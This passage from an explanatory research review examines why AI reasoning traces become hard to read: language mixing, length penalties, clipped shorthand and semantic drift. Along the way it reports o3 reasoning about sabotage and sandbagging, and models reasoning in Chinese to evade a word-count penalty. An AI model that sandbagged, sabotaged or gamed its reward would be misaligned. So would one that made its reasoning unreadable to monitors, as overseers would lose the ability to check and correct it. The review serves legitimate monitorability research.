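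Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.72 to almost 1 between the two, and take this as a sign that mixing reflects how the model processes the problem internally. But the correlations cover only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. Latin script is prevalent in the intermediate layers even when the model eventually writes Hindi, which is stronger evidence.

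### Accurate switches and frequent switches

In a larger study, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined the quality of language switching separately from its quantity. They first collected about 7,000 responses from 15 models in 18 languages. In these responses, the density of switching (how often a token is in a different language from the one before it) had no significant relation to whether the answer was correct.

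They then fine-tuned three models in 120 ways and analysed 80,532 responses to multiple-choice and common-sense questions in seven languages, including Swahili, Hindi and Yoruba. Responses that reasoned mainly in English had about 54% higher odds of being correct than those that reasoned mainly in the question's language. Mixed responses were more likely to be correct when the switches used words with the right meaning (a coefficient of +0.18 in log odds) and when the balance of languages was more even (+0.18). They were less likely to be correct when the switching was denser (−0.10) or sounded more fluent (−0.07).

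Fluent sentences can still contain the wrong words. Mixed-language reasoning about Burmese questions, for example, scored high for fluency but lower for accuracy. Another language model gave these scores, and its fluency ratings correlated only moderately (0.45) with human ratings of an existing collection of mixed-language text.

Lin and Jurgens's statistical model allows for differences between models, languages and questions, but the results are still associations. A model that interprets a Swahili question correctly will probably also translate its key terms correctly and answer it correctly, even if translating them doesn't help. Dense switching could likewise result from difficulty with a question. Li and colleagues saw QwQ-32B-Preview change language completely when it was stuck, often without reaching the right answer afterwards.

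In the fine-tuning experiments, training on plain translation into English, with no reasoning, made later switches more accurate and less dense. It also raised accuracy by 1.7 points in low-resource languages, those with little training text. Training on examples of mixed-language reasoning changed the models' switching very little. These results give some evidence that much of the useful switching is translation of the question into a language the model handles better.

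### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

The multilingual studies mostly cover models with publicly released weights. Evidence about OpenAI's models comes from the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a programming model. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

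thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, quotes these figures beside the results of Apollo's sabotage tests. If the reasoning came from tests like those, the rate in everyday programming could be different. Counting scripts also misses any words from languages such as Spanish or German.

According to the card, the foreign words often fit the meaning of the surrounding English sentence, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. A Chinese word that fits its English sentence resembles the switches that Li and colleagues found in QwQ-32B-Preview. Foreign words in a loop are more like o3's "disclaim disclaim illusions", but a single percentage counts both kinds.

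### Is language mixing drift?

Many of the published examples of language switching look like ordinary bilingual writing. QwQ-32B-Preview ended a Chinese sentence about division by zero with the English word "undefined". Li and colleagues point out that the usual Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. The same model used English names such as "Cauchy" and "Pythagorean identity" in Chinese proofs, as a student with English textbooks might. Lin and Jurgens found that models quoted a question in its original language and then reasoned about it in another, which people also do.

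Base models also mix languages. Qwen2.5-32B did so in 14.8% of its responses, more often than its chat version. Li and colleagues argue that chat training suppresses switching because people prefer responses in a single language. Part of the increase in reasoning models may therefore be a return to the base model's behavior.

A return to earlier behavior can't explain QwQ-32B-Preview's 77.4% rate of language mixing. If each response counts as either mixed or unmixed, the KL divergence between this model and the Qwen base model is about 0.98, nearly twice the 0.51 in the "grooming" and "dog" example, though greedy decoding makes this a rough figure. A model can move far from the distribution of human text by doing something people do, but much more often, even if a bilingual engineer could have written every sentence.

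Li and colleagues' data show no such increase in language mixing for R1-Zero, the best-known case. Comparing R1-Zero with its base model, using sampled tokens and cutting off the base model's rambling, would show whether reinforcement learning made R1-Zero mix languages more.

Models sometimes choose languages in ways that are harder to match to human habits. Lin and Jurgens found that Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, whereas people usually mix languages that their community shares. Few Thai speakers would reason in Chinese just because they had read more Chinese than Thai. Some switches have no evident purpose. In one English problem about imaginary coins, QwQ-32B-Preview worked almost entirely in English, wrote "the consistent result is" in Chinese just before giving the value, and then returned to English.

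## Does pressure for short reasoning produce clipped phrasing?

Long reasoning is slow and expensive to generate, so many developers train models to keep it short. They often use a length penalty, which reduces the model's reward when its reasoning is longer. A model that leaves out "the" and "is" can reach the same answer in fewer tokens, so length penalties are a plausible cause of clipped phrasing.

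### How a length penalty enters the reward

In the simplest length penalty, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each token reduces the reward by a small fixed amount, such as 0.0001. A correct rollout then earns 0.90 if it is 1,000 tokens long and 0.92 if it is 800 tokens long. Another 1,000 tokens of checking would reduce the reward by 0.10, so checking increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

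A difference of 0.02 can have a large effect because training compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, and half are 800 tokens long and half 1,000, the average reward is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Under the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*, the short rollouts then get a rating of +1 and the long ones −1. If only four are correct, two of each length, and the 12 wrong ones are all 1,000 tokens long, the correct rollouts get +1.75 if they are short and +1.71 if they are long. Like R1's language reward, the penalty therefore mostly affects problems the model already solves.

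A strong length penalty can raise a model's reward for shorter responses even when more of its answers are wrong. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a run in which the small model Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.005 of reward per token. Within 50 training steps, its average response to school maths problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. On these figures, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the penalty fell by more than the reward for correct answers.

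Other developers use gentler penalties. Mistral, in *Magistral* (2025), uses a penalty that is zero until a response approaches the maximum length and then rises to 0.1. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, penalize a rollout only if it is longer than the median and every rollout for that problem is correct, so a model gains nothing by giving a short wrong answer.

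All these formulas count tokens, regardless of how the model saves them. It can skip a step or write the step in fewer words, and only the second makes the phrasing clipped.

### Clipped reasoning in DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek V3.2 is a good model to examine because anyone can read its chain of thought and DeepSeek has said that it used a length penalty. For reasoning tasks, the reward combined this penalty with a reward for correct outcomes and a language consistency reward like R1's (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

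In 2026, 1a3orn gave the model logic puzzles about the order of several events named after animals. A program can generate such puzzles endlessly, so the model had almost certainly never seen these ones. Its reasoning began in mostly complete sentences, with an occasional missing verb. Much later in the same chain of thought, it left out verbs and spaces and wrote in short, informal fragments.

1a3orn tracked the change with two crude measures. Forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are", made up a shrinking share of the words. Spaces after punctuation also became less common, as in "1,2,3,4" instead of "1, 2, 3, 4".

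A length penalty could explain why V3.2's phrasing is clipped, but it doesn't readily explain why it gets more clipped as the reasoning goes on. If every token adds the same penalty, leaving out an "is" reduces the total by the same amount in the first line as in the last. A penalty like Mistral's fits the pattern better, since it applies only to long responses and the final length is uncertain at the start. The content may also change along the way. Someone solving such a puzzle might first restate the rules, which takes full sentences, and then run through possible orders, which are mostly lists.

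DeepSeek has released a variant, V3.2-Speciale, that it trained with a reduced length penalty. If the penalty causes the clipped phrasing, Speciale should write fuller sentences on the same puzzles. This would be a rough test, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added a reward method for mathematical proofs.

### Abbreviations that save nothing

Many people expect length penalties to push models out of English and into a more efficient private language. If that were happening, the new wording should express the same thing in fewer tokens. 1a3orn checked this on a puzzle for which V3.2 had given each animal an abbreviation:

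| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

The abbreviations did not save tokens later in the reasoning either. A 92-token passage of shorthand took 89 tokens when 1a3orn restored the full words and changed nothing else. "Dg" has fewer letters than "Dog" but not necessarily fewer tokens, because a common English word often has a token of its own.

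This is strong evidence that saving tokens was not why V3.2 learned these abbreviations. It is weaker evidence about the missing verbs, because leaving out "is" usually does save a token. The passage is also only one sample, and the penalty for three wasted tokens would be only 0.0003 at the rate in the earlier example. A penalty that small might not remove a useless habit even after long training.

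### Human notes as the source

1a3orn thinks the model is imitating people's rough notes. People working quickly abbreviate names and drop verbs to save effort, and a base model learns to write the same way. On this account, V3.2 writes "Dg" because a person might, regardless of how many tokens the abbreviation uses.

The occasional Chinese words in these chains of thought support this. They are more likely to appear late in V3.2's reasoning, and Li and colleagues' study of language mixing similarly found slightly more switches per token in longer responses. Most of the words make sense in context, such as 至少 ("at least") in an English sentence. A few make no sense as written but are pronounced exactly like words that would.

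In one example, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The final characters are both pronounced dào. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters and then choosing a character, so they can easily pick the wrong one. The model most likely learned the mistake from text that people had typed.

The mistake is good evidence that the phrase came from human text, though not necessarily from private notes, since people presumably make the same mistake in chat messages and forum posts. 1a3orn saw such errors only a few times. The broader conclusion that the models are imitating human shorthand is based on an impression from reading hundreds of chains of thought by various open-weight models.

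Imitation and length pressure can also work together. Reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model already produces now and then, and a base model has already learned a shorter style from people's notes. A length penalty could make that whole style more common without selecting each of its features. V3.2 would then leave out verbs, which saves tokens, but also write "Dg" even though that uses extra tokens.

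Some readers of 1a3orn's study replied that human shorthand can be unreadable too. One said a writer could invent new kinds of unintelligible text that would still technically be English. Another compared o3's reasoning before safety training to phone notes in a personal shorthand that had evolved over time and that probably nobody else could read.

I think this reply is right about legibility but doesn't undermine 1a3orn's claim about where the style comes from. Even if a person might have chosen every abbreviation, a monitor that sees only an excerpt of V3.2's chain of thought can't look up what "Dg" means, as a reader with the whole chain can.

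1a3orn expects reasoning to become denser as models improve. But a good essayist already says far more in a paragraph than these models do, so the models' reasoning could become much denser and still be ordinary English.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

V3.2 has only one published training run, with one penalty, so it can't show what the penalty changed. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) varied the penalty to help explain the dense prose that recent models write for users. They trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence.

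Most of the events allowed two phrasings that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". People use both, depending on the context. Clark and colleagues trained 24 versions of the model, each with a length penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 per token. Half also had a KL penalty to keep them near the original model.

Without the KL penalty, every version trained with a length penalty left out "that" more than 98% of the time. These versions also became more likely to omit it than include it in constructions they had not been trained on, such as "was sure that the door was locked". Among four less similar constructions, the only shift was from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and it occurred only without the KL penalty.

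In the versions trained with neither penalty, the preference for the shorter phrasing ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Reinforcement learning can therefore push a choice of wording to an extreme even when both options earn the same reward. The length penalty made every run go to the same extreme.

Clark and colleagues also derive how far the model should eventually move when both penalties apply. The odds of the shorter phrasing are its original odds multiplied by e^(λΔ/β), where λ is the cost per token, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β is the multiplier on the KL penalty. They used a β of 0.04. If the original model chose each phrasing half the time and the shorter one saves one token, the formula gives:

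| Cost per token | Odds multiplied by | Predicted use of the shorter phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.28 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.12 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 92% |

The formula helps explain why a length penalty would favour human shorthand over an invented code. If the original model gives a made-up abbreviation odds of one in a million, saving one token raises them to 12 in a million at most. A code that saved ten tokens at a time could still become common at the highest penalty, but only if the model happened to produce it during training. Developers also don't always use a strong KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak one, or none, can work better for mathematics.

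This experiment could not have produced clipped phrasing, because the model earned a reward only for a complete sentence that repeated phrases such as "the cat" word for word. Dropping an article would have lost the reward. The model also wrote no chain of thought. The result is good evidence that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but only within normal English.

Li, Duo and colleagues tested a length penalty on real chains of thought by training Qwen3-30B-A3B for accuracy, then for 15 steps with the penalty, then for accuracy again. Responses became 21% shorter during the penalized steps, but the reduction shrank to 10% after the penalty ended. In another experiment, training with a length penalty only on maths problems also made answers to programming problems 32% shorter, so a penalty can affect tasks where the developer never applied it.

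The reasoning reportedly became compressed while length was penalized, with fewer uses of "but" and "however", and largely returned to more human-like language afterwards. This reversal is the most direct evidence that length pressure affects the style of reasoning. However, a model that writes "but" less often may be second-guessing itself less, so some of the change may be in content rather than style.

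Reasoning can also become much shorter while staying in full sentences. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of four to eight billion parameters under three kinds of length pressure: a fixed cutoff, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than the other rollouts. Some chains of thought shrank by 70% or more. In one test, even the shortest chains could include a sentence like "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects".

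These models mostly lost content. In a test with medical questions, Lewis-Lim et al. added a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Another model then read the chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Under the tightest target length, the score for detecting this influence in Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. When Qwen3-8B's answer matched the hint, the judging model classified the hint as ignored in 40% of cases, up from 6%.

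Milder length pressure usually lowered the scores on this test by 0.1 or less. When the influence was the user's views instead of a medical hint, no model's score fell by more than 0.08. The shorter reasoning was often less useful for predicting how a model would answer similar questions, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent, which clearer writing would not fix.

Comparisons between finished models also link brevity to reasoning that is harder for weaker models to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models. They gave partial chains to two much weaker models and measured how often those models then solved the problem. Mistral's Magistral-Small, which tied for the second-shortest reasoning, helped the weaker models least, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had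 the third-longest, helped them most.

Across all 12 models, the published ranks for brevity and helpfulness have a correlation of about −0.8. This is a reason to worry about short reasoning, but it isn't evidence that clipped phrasing is the problem. The models also differ in size, training and many other respects, and a weak model probably has more trouble with reasoning that skips a step than with reasoning that leaves out words like "the".

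Length pressure may also produce language mixing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues that penalized models for the number of words they used. The penalty had no consistent effect on monitoring, but models learned to get around it by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by spaces would count a long Chinese sentence as one word.

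### Odd words that make reasoning longer

A length penalty could explain some of o3's missing articles, as in "we can sabotage in more direct way", but not its repeated words, because every repetition adds tokens. The sandbagging reasoning that contained "they parted disclaim marinade" 100 times used at least 400 tokens on that phrase. A penalty of 0.0001 per token would reduce the reward by at least 0.04 for text that contributed nothing obvious to the answer.

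Length pressure does not explain why o3 gave old words new meanings, since calling a grader an "aggregator" does not shorten the text. Schoen expects length penalties to produce some compression, since nearly every developer uses one, but considers semantic drift the harder problem for legibility. A length penalty cannot explain R1-Zero's language mixing either, because its reward did not include one.

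1a3orn argues that as long as strange wording like o3's is less efficient than English, developers have a financial reason to get rid of it, and good reinforcement learning should also favour something shorter. This seems right for a well-designed penalty, but a crude limit on length can have the opposite effect. When Li, Duo and colleagues cut rollouts off at a target length instead of reducing their reward, training became unstable and responses got longer on average, with many containing a meaningless repeated pattern. However, the model's accuracy also collapsed, which did not happen to o3.

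## Does drift follow when nothing rewards readability?

Length pressure leaves much of o3's odd language unexplained. Another proposed cause is that outcome-based reinforcement learning does not reward readability, so the language can drift. Sullivan and Koller turned this idea into three theorems in October 2026 and tested part of it on small models. Their work follows earlier experiments on agents that learned to communicate for a reward.

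### Agents that invented or distorted language

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained simulated agents that had never seen human text. The agents moved around a flat surface with coloured landmarks, and each had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the green landmark. They could send each other any of 20 abstract symbols. During training, symbols came to stand for particular actions, colours and agents, so a typical message amounted to "go to" followed by "green".

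Sullivan and Koller cite this as a case where a reward for reaching goals was enough to produce a language. But Mordatch and Abbeel also rewarded the agents for reusing popular symbols and for predicting each other's goals.

Agents that start with human language can lose it. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found that agents pretrained on natural language could quickly diverge from it when the reward depended only on success at a task. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. They then had people take the listener's place. On the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time, the results were:

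| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human text | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |

The speaker trained without human text developed a code that worked almost perfectly with its partner but that people couldn't understand. The speaker that first learned from captions and then trained on reward alone wrote "it is camping camping [...] camping", which looks a lot like o3's loops. When a KL penalty was added to keep it close to the captioning model, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent".

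Lazaridou and colleagues also found drift that leaves the grammar intact. One speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. Another wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, but its partner still chose the right one. The sentence had apparently gained a further meaning for the pair that a person couldn't know. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift and consider it the hardest kind to detect automatically, because the sentence is fluent and true.

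A reasoning model reads its own chain of thought and has no separate partner. If training gives a word a private meaning, it can also teach the model to read the word that way. But general-purpose models may drift less than agents that play a single game. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) proved that training on many tasks eliminates semantic drift in one family of signalling games, and found that it reduced drift in a more complex strategy game.

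### Drift as a distance from human writing

Sullivan and Koller define language drift for a model that receives a question and writes a chain of thought and an answer. For any question, people would write various combinations of reasoning and answer with various probabilities, and the model has its own probabilities for the same combinations. Drift is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the questions people ask:

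LD(π) = E<sub>x</sub> [ D<sub>KL</sub>( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a question, P is the distribution of human writing and π is the model. This version of the KL divergence averages over what people write, so drift is large when the model has almost stopped writing things that people often write.

Suppose that at one point in a solution people write "sum" 90% of the time and "total" 10% of the time, and that everything else stays the same. The drift, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is:

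| Model writes "sum" | Model writes "total" | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 5.89 |

Outcome-based training gives all four models the same reward if their answers are equally good, so it doesn't favour the model in the top row over the one in the bottom row.

But the model in the bottom row is as easy to read as a person, because "total" is a clear replacement for "sum". The definition measures how far the model's word use is from people's, so it gives the same 5.89 nats whether the model replaces "sum" with "total" or "marinade", provided people use those two words equally often.

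It can also give a low figure to a model with serious problems. A model that writes exactly like people in half its rollouts and produces gibberish in the other half has drifted by at most 0.69 nats, because it still produces every human text at least half as often as people do. Occasional loops like o3's "disclaim disclaim illusions" would barely raise the figure. The definition suits a proof about probability distributions, but results based on it don't directly show how legible a model's writing is.

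### What each kind of training allows

The theorems describe training very loosely. Any series of models counts as a reinforcement learning run if the expected reward never falls from one model to the next, and as a fine-tuning run if the fit to the example texts never gets worse.

To show that outcome-based reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift, Sullivan and Koller construct a perverse model that gives the best answer to every question, but always after the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write. Suppose they blend it with the starting model, so that the blend behaves like the perverse model 99.9% of the time and like the starting model otherwise. The blend's reward is at least as high as the starting model's, so it counts as a valid next step in the run. Yet it writes ordinary reasoning a thousand times less often, which adds about 6.9 nats of drift (the natural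 logarithm of 1,000). Shrinking the starting model's share further increases the drift without limit and never lowers the reward.

The same trick fails for supervised fine-tuning, because the penalty there depends on the probability the model gives to the example text. Suppose the examples use "sum" and "total" as often as people do, and the model starts at 50% for each. Its average penalty at that word is 0.69. If it wrote "sum" only 10% of the time, the penalty would be 2.08, and at 0.1% it would be 6.22. A run whose fit to the examples never gets worse can't reach either probability, because its penalty can't rise above 0.69. The full proof extends this to whole texts and questions, and shows that a single finite limit applies to the drift of every fine-tuning run on a given set of examples.

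The limit may be enormous, though. It depends on the largest ratio between how likely people are to write a text and how likely that text is under the distribution that supplied the examples. If people were twice as likely as that distribution to produce each token of a 1,000-token text, the ratio for that text would be about 10<sup>301</sup>. A limit that large would not rule out anything seen in practice.

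The limit also depends on the examples. A model fine-tuned on gibberish would write gibberish, and the theorem would still hold. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Schoen's finding that o3's repeated strings became much more common after the safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning.

### Permitting drift is not causing it

Sullivan and Koller say their reinforcement learning result describes the most drift that could occur. A real run can only reinforce text that the model samples. If a model picked 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, any given string would have a probability of 10<sup>−500</sup>, so the model would never sample the perverse model's reasoning by chance. Training could only approach that reasoning through a long series of smaller changes, and the theorem doesn't show whether training tends to make them.

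There is a good argument that drift doesn't follow. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, showed that keeping a model's correct rollouts and discarding its wrong ones gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. Wording therefore shifts only to the extent that it correlates with correctness. In the "sum" example, if both words lead to correct answers equally often, 90% of the correct rollouts still contain "sum". Even if rollouts with "total" were right twice as often, their share would rise only from 10% to 18% in one round.

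Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one. They also trained the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with a reward for correctness and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning made the model about as accurate on the new task as supervised fine-tuning did, with less loss of ability on other tasks. In the chemistry experiment, they varied whether the method learned from the model's own samples and whether it penalized wrong answers. Only learning from the model's own samples kept the KL divergence small.

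This seems to contradict Sullivan and Koller's contrast between the methods because the two papers compare different things. Sullivan and Koller ask how far from human writing any run on a fixed set of examples could take a model. Shenfeld and colleagues measure distance from the starting model, and they note that someone can choose examples arbitrarily far from what the model would write. Fine-tuning on solutions that people wrote could take a model far from its starting point while bringing it closer to human writing.

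Measurements on a larger model agree with Shenfeld and colleagues' results. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning, using text the trained versions had written. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for a version trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% for one trained with tighter constraints. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Still, the wording of the first version could have shifted at up to 170 places in a 1,000-token chain of thought, and the study's measure doesn't distinguish an odd word from a better next step.

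Real training also departs from the ideal because it uses a limited number of rollouts. One of two equally good words can become more likely than the other by chance, as in Clark and colleagues' runs without penalties. A reward that doesn't depend on wording may therefore still cause some drift, though in no particular direction.

Sullivan and Koller propose, more specifically, that drift depends on whether the model can already solve the task occasionally. If it can, training can work mostly by making its existing solutions more frequent, and its language should change little. If the task is new to the model, it has to discover new behaviour, and they expect new language to arise as a side effect because nothing constrains the words during the search.

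### Three small models and school arithmetic

To test this, they trained three base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning. They chose weak models so that easy problems could stand in for problems at the frontier.

Each model went through both kinds of training with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. The reinforcement learning used DAPO, a variant of DeepSeek's method, with 64 or 128 rollouts per question because correct answers were rare at first.

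Nobody can calculate the human-text distribution, so Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead of drift. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then read each fragment, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer. A guess counted as a success if it matched the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

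In the results below, the legibility gap is the area between the curves for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. A negative gap means readers found the reasoning of the model trained with reinforcement learning harder to follow. "Sibling readers" are the other four runs of the same model with the same training method.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility gap, chat models | Legibility gap, sibling readers |
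|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Before training, the models answered the question, then invented another and answered that too. Only the last answer was graded, so Qwen scored 20%, although its first answer was right in another 41% of cases. Much of its improvement therefore came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn far more of the task itself, and they were the models whose reasoning readers found harder to follow after reinforcement learning.

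A less accurate model might also write more confused reasoning, which would make the comparison unfair, so Sullivan and Koller repeated the comparison with saved versions that had similar accuracy. The gaps for the chat models were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and +0.01 for Qwen, so differences in accuracy don't explain the pattern.

They also checked whether the chains of thought affected the models' answers. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different question, the probability of its original answer fell in every case.

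The results fit the hypothesis about new tasks, but they come from only three models. Qwen differs from the other two in size, original training data and accuracy, any of which could explain why it stayed legible. Gemma's result is also slightly harder to explain. Its accuracy quadrupled, which suggests even more new behaviour than in Llama, but its legibility gap was smaller. Sullivan and Koller reply that Gemma succeeded so rarely that training had little to reinforce and couldn't change it much. That is plausible, but it means the hypothesis could have explained either a larger or a smaller gap than Llama's.

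The fine-tuned models had also learned from tidy solutions, so their advantage could mean that reinforcement learning made the reasoning less legible or that fine-tuning made it more legible. Reasoning from the untrained models would have helped separate these possibilities, but Sullivan and Koller didn't give the readers any. The test is also sensitive to layout, since a reader can guess the answer sooner if the chain of thought reaches it sooner.

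Some of the published traces contain strange language. Asked for a number two less than 25, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "2 - 25 = 23". In another problem, Gemma wrote that Lily had 100 friends instead of the 50 given in the question, then added 20 to reach the correct total of 120. These might be the beginnings of a private notation, with "2 - 25" meaning "2 fewer than 25", or ordinary mistakes by very weak models that happened to produce the right results.

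The fine-tuned Gemma made such mistakes too. In a problem about a traffic jam, it wrote "15 - 15 = 5" but still got the right answer. A reader could conclude that the meaning of "2 - 25" had changed only if Llama used it the same way across many problems.

### Did each run drift in its own direction?

For Llama and Gemma, siblings had more trouble with each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own way, so even a model trained on the same data might be unable to monitor another.

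Their conclusion is reasonable, but another explanation also fits the results. Fine-tuned siblings all learn to imitate the same solutions, so they should find each other's reasoning easy to read. Reinforcement-learned siblings might do worse because their reasoning is unclear to every reader, even if the runs did not drift in different directions. For both Llama and Gemma, the gap was smaller with sibling readers than with the chat models. This could mean that siblings share some of the drift, although the two tests used different prompts and the readers had different abilities. A more direct test would compare how well each run reads its own reasoning with how well it reads its siblings'.

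Qwen's reinforcement-learned versions, by contrast, could follow each other much better than its fine-tuned versions could. This is what one would expect if training mostly strengthened habits that all five runs inherited from the same base model.

### Does limiting drift cost accuracy?

The remaining theorem, which has the most worrying implication, is that for any cap on drift, a higher cap would permit a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift if they want to keep improving models through outcome-based training.

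The proof relies on people making mistakes. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer, so it gives every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give those other answers, and KL divergence is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something people write, so this ideal model is infinitely far from human text. Blending a little of it into the best model under some cap on divergence raises the reward. The blend must therefore exceed the cap, or the original wouldn't have been the best model under it.

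A model can drift without using a single strange word. Suppose people always write the same correct working but copy the final number wrongly 10% of the time. A model that writes that working and copies the number correctly 99.9% of the time has drifted by 0.37 nats. At 99.9999% the drift is 1.06 nats, and at 100% it is infinite. Under a cap of 1.06 nats, the model would get one answer in a million wrong, and all of its drift would come from copying more carefully than people do.

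Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, and that they haven't established how much reward a model would lose under a realistic cap. They argue that the answers can't be all that changes on problems people usually get wrong. If a model kept people's mistaken reasoning but gave correct answers, the reasoning would no longer mean what it appears to mean.

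But a model could also write the correct reasoning that people produce only occasionally. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 1% of the time, and a model writes one of their correct solutions 99% of the time. Its drift is about 4.5 nats, even though a good mathematician could have written any of those solutions. So the theorem shows that a better model must differ from the average person, but it doesn't show that people won't be able to read its reasoning.

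Sullivan and Koller didn't test this theorem experimentally. They suggest it may explain why R1's language reward lowered performance, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Other experiments come closer to testing whether readable reasoning lowers accuracy.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. They then trained a smaller model to judge whether solutions were correct, and rewarded the larger one for solutions that were both correct and convincing to the smaller one. To stop the larger model from merely learning to persuade, they also had it play a "sneaky" role, in which they rewarded it for convincing but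 wrong solutions, and trained the smaller model to catch these.

The resulting solutions stayed legible. They were correct more often than the starting model's, but less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. It shrank in later rounds of training, so part of it may reflect the method rather than an unavoidable loss.

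A more recent experiment found almost no tax. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle. They removed any statement of the answer from the chain of thought and had GPT-4o-mini work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without it. If the two results matched, they counted the reasoning as sufficient, meaning a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone.

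With a reward only for correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding a reward for sufficiency reversed the decline and left accuracy about the same. The model could have raised sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, but sufficiency still improved when Yu and colleagues removed paraphrases of the question before testing.

Fine-tuning the model on 64 explanations by o3-mini before reinforcement learning also helped. On eight tasks where the reasoning had become almost useless to a reader, sufficiency ended at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy rose as well.

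Yu and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that new tasks produce the most drift. Sufficiency rose reliably where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. On the tasks with the least informative reasoning, a model trained to answer immediately did as well as the reasoning model or slightly better. The reasoning apparently wasn't necessary for these tasks, so it could shrink into a vague plan without affecting the reward. This deterioration differs from a private language because the text has no hidden meaning.

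The choice of training problems also seems to matter. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that outcome-based training can make reasoning easier to monitor, but that the gains depend strongly on the training data.

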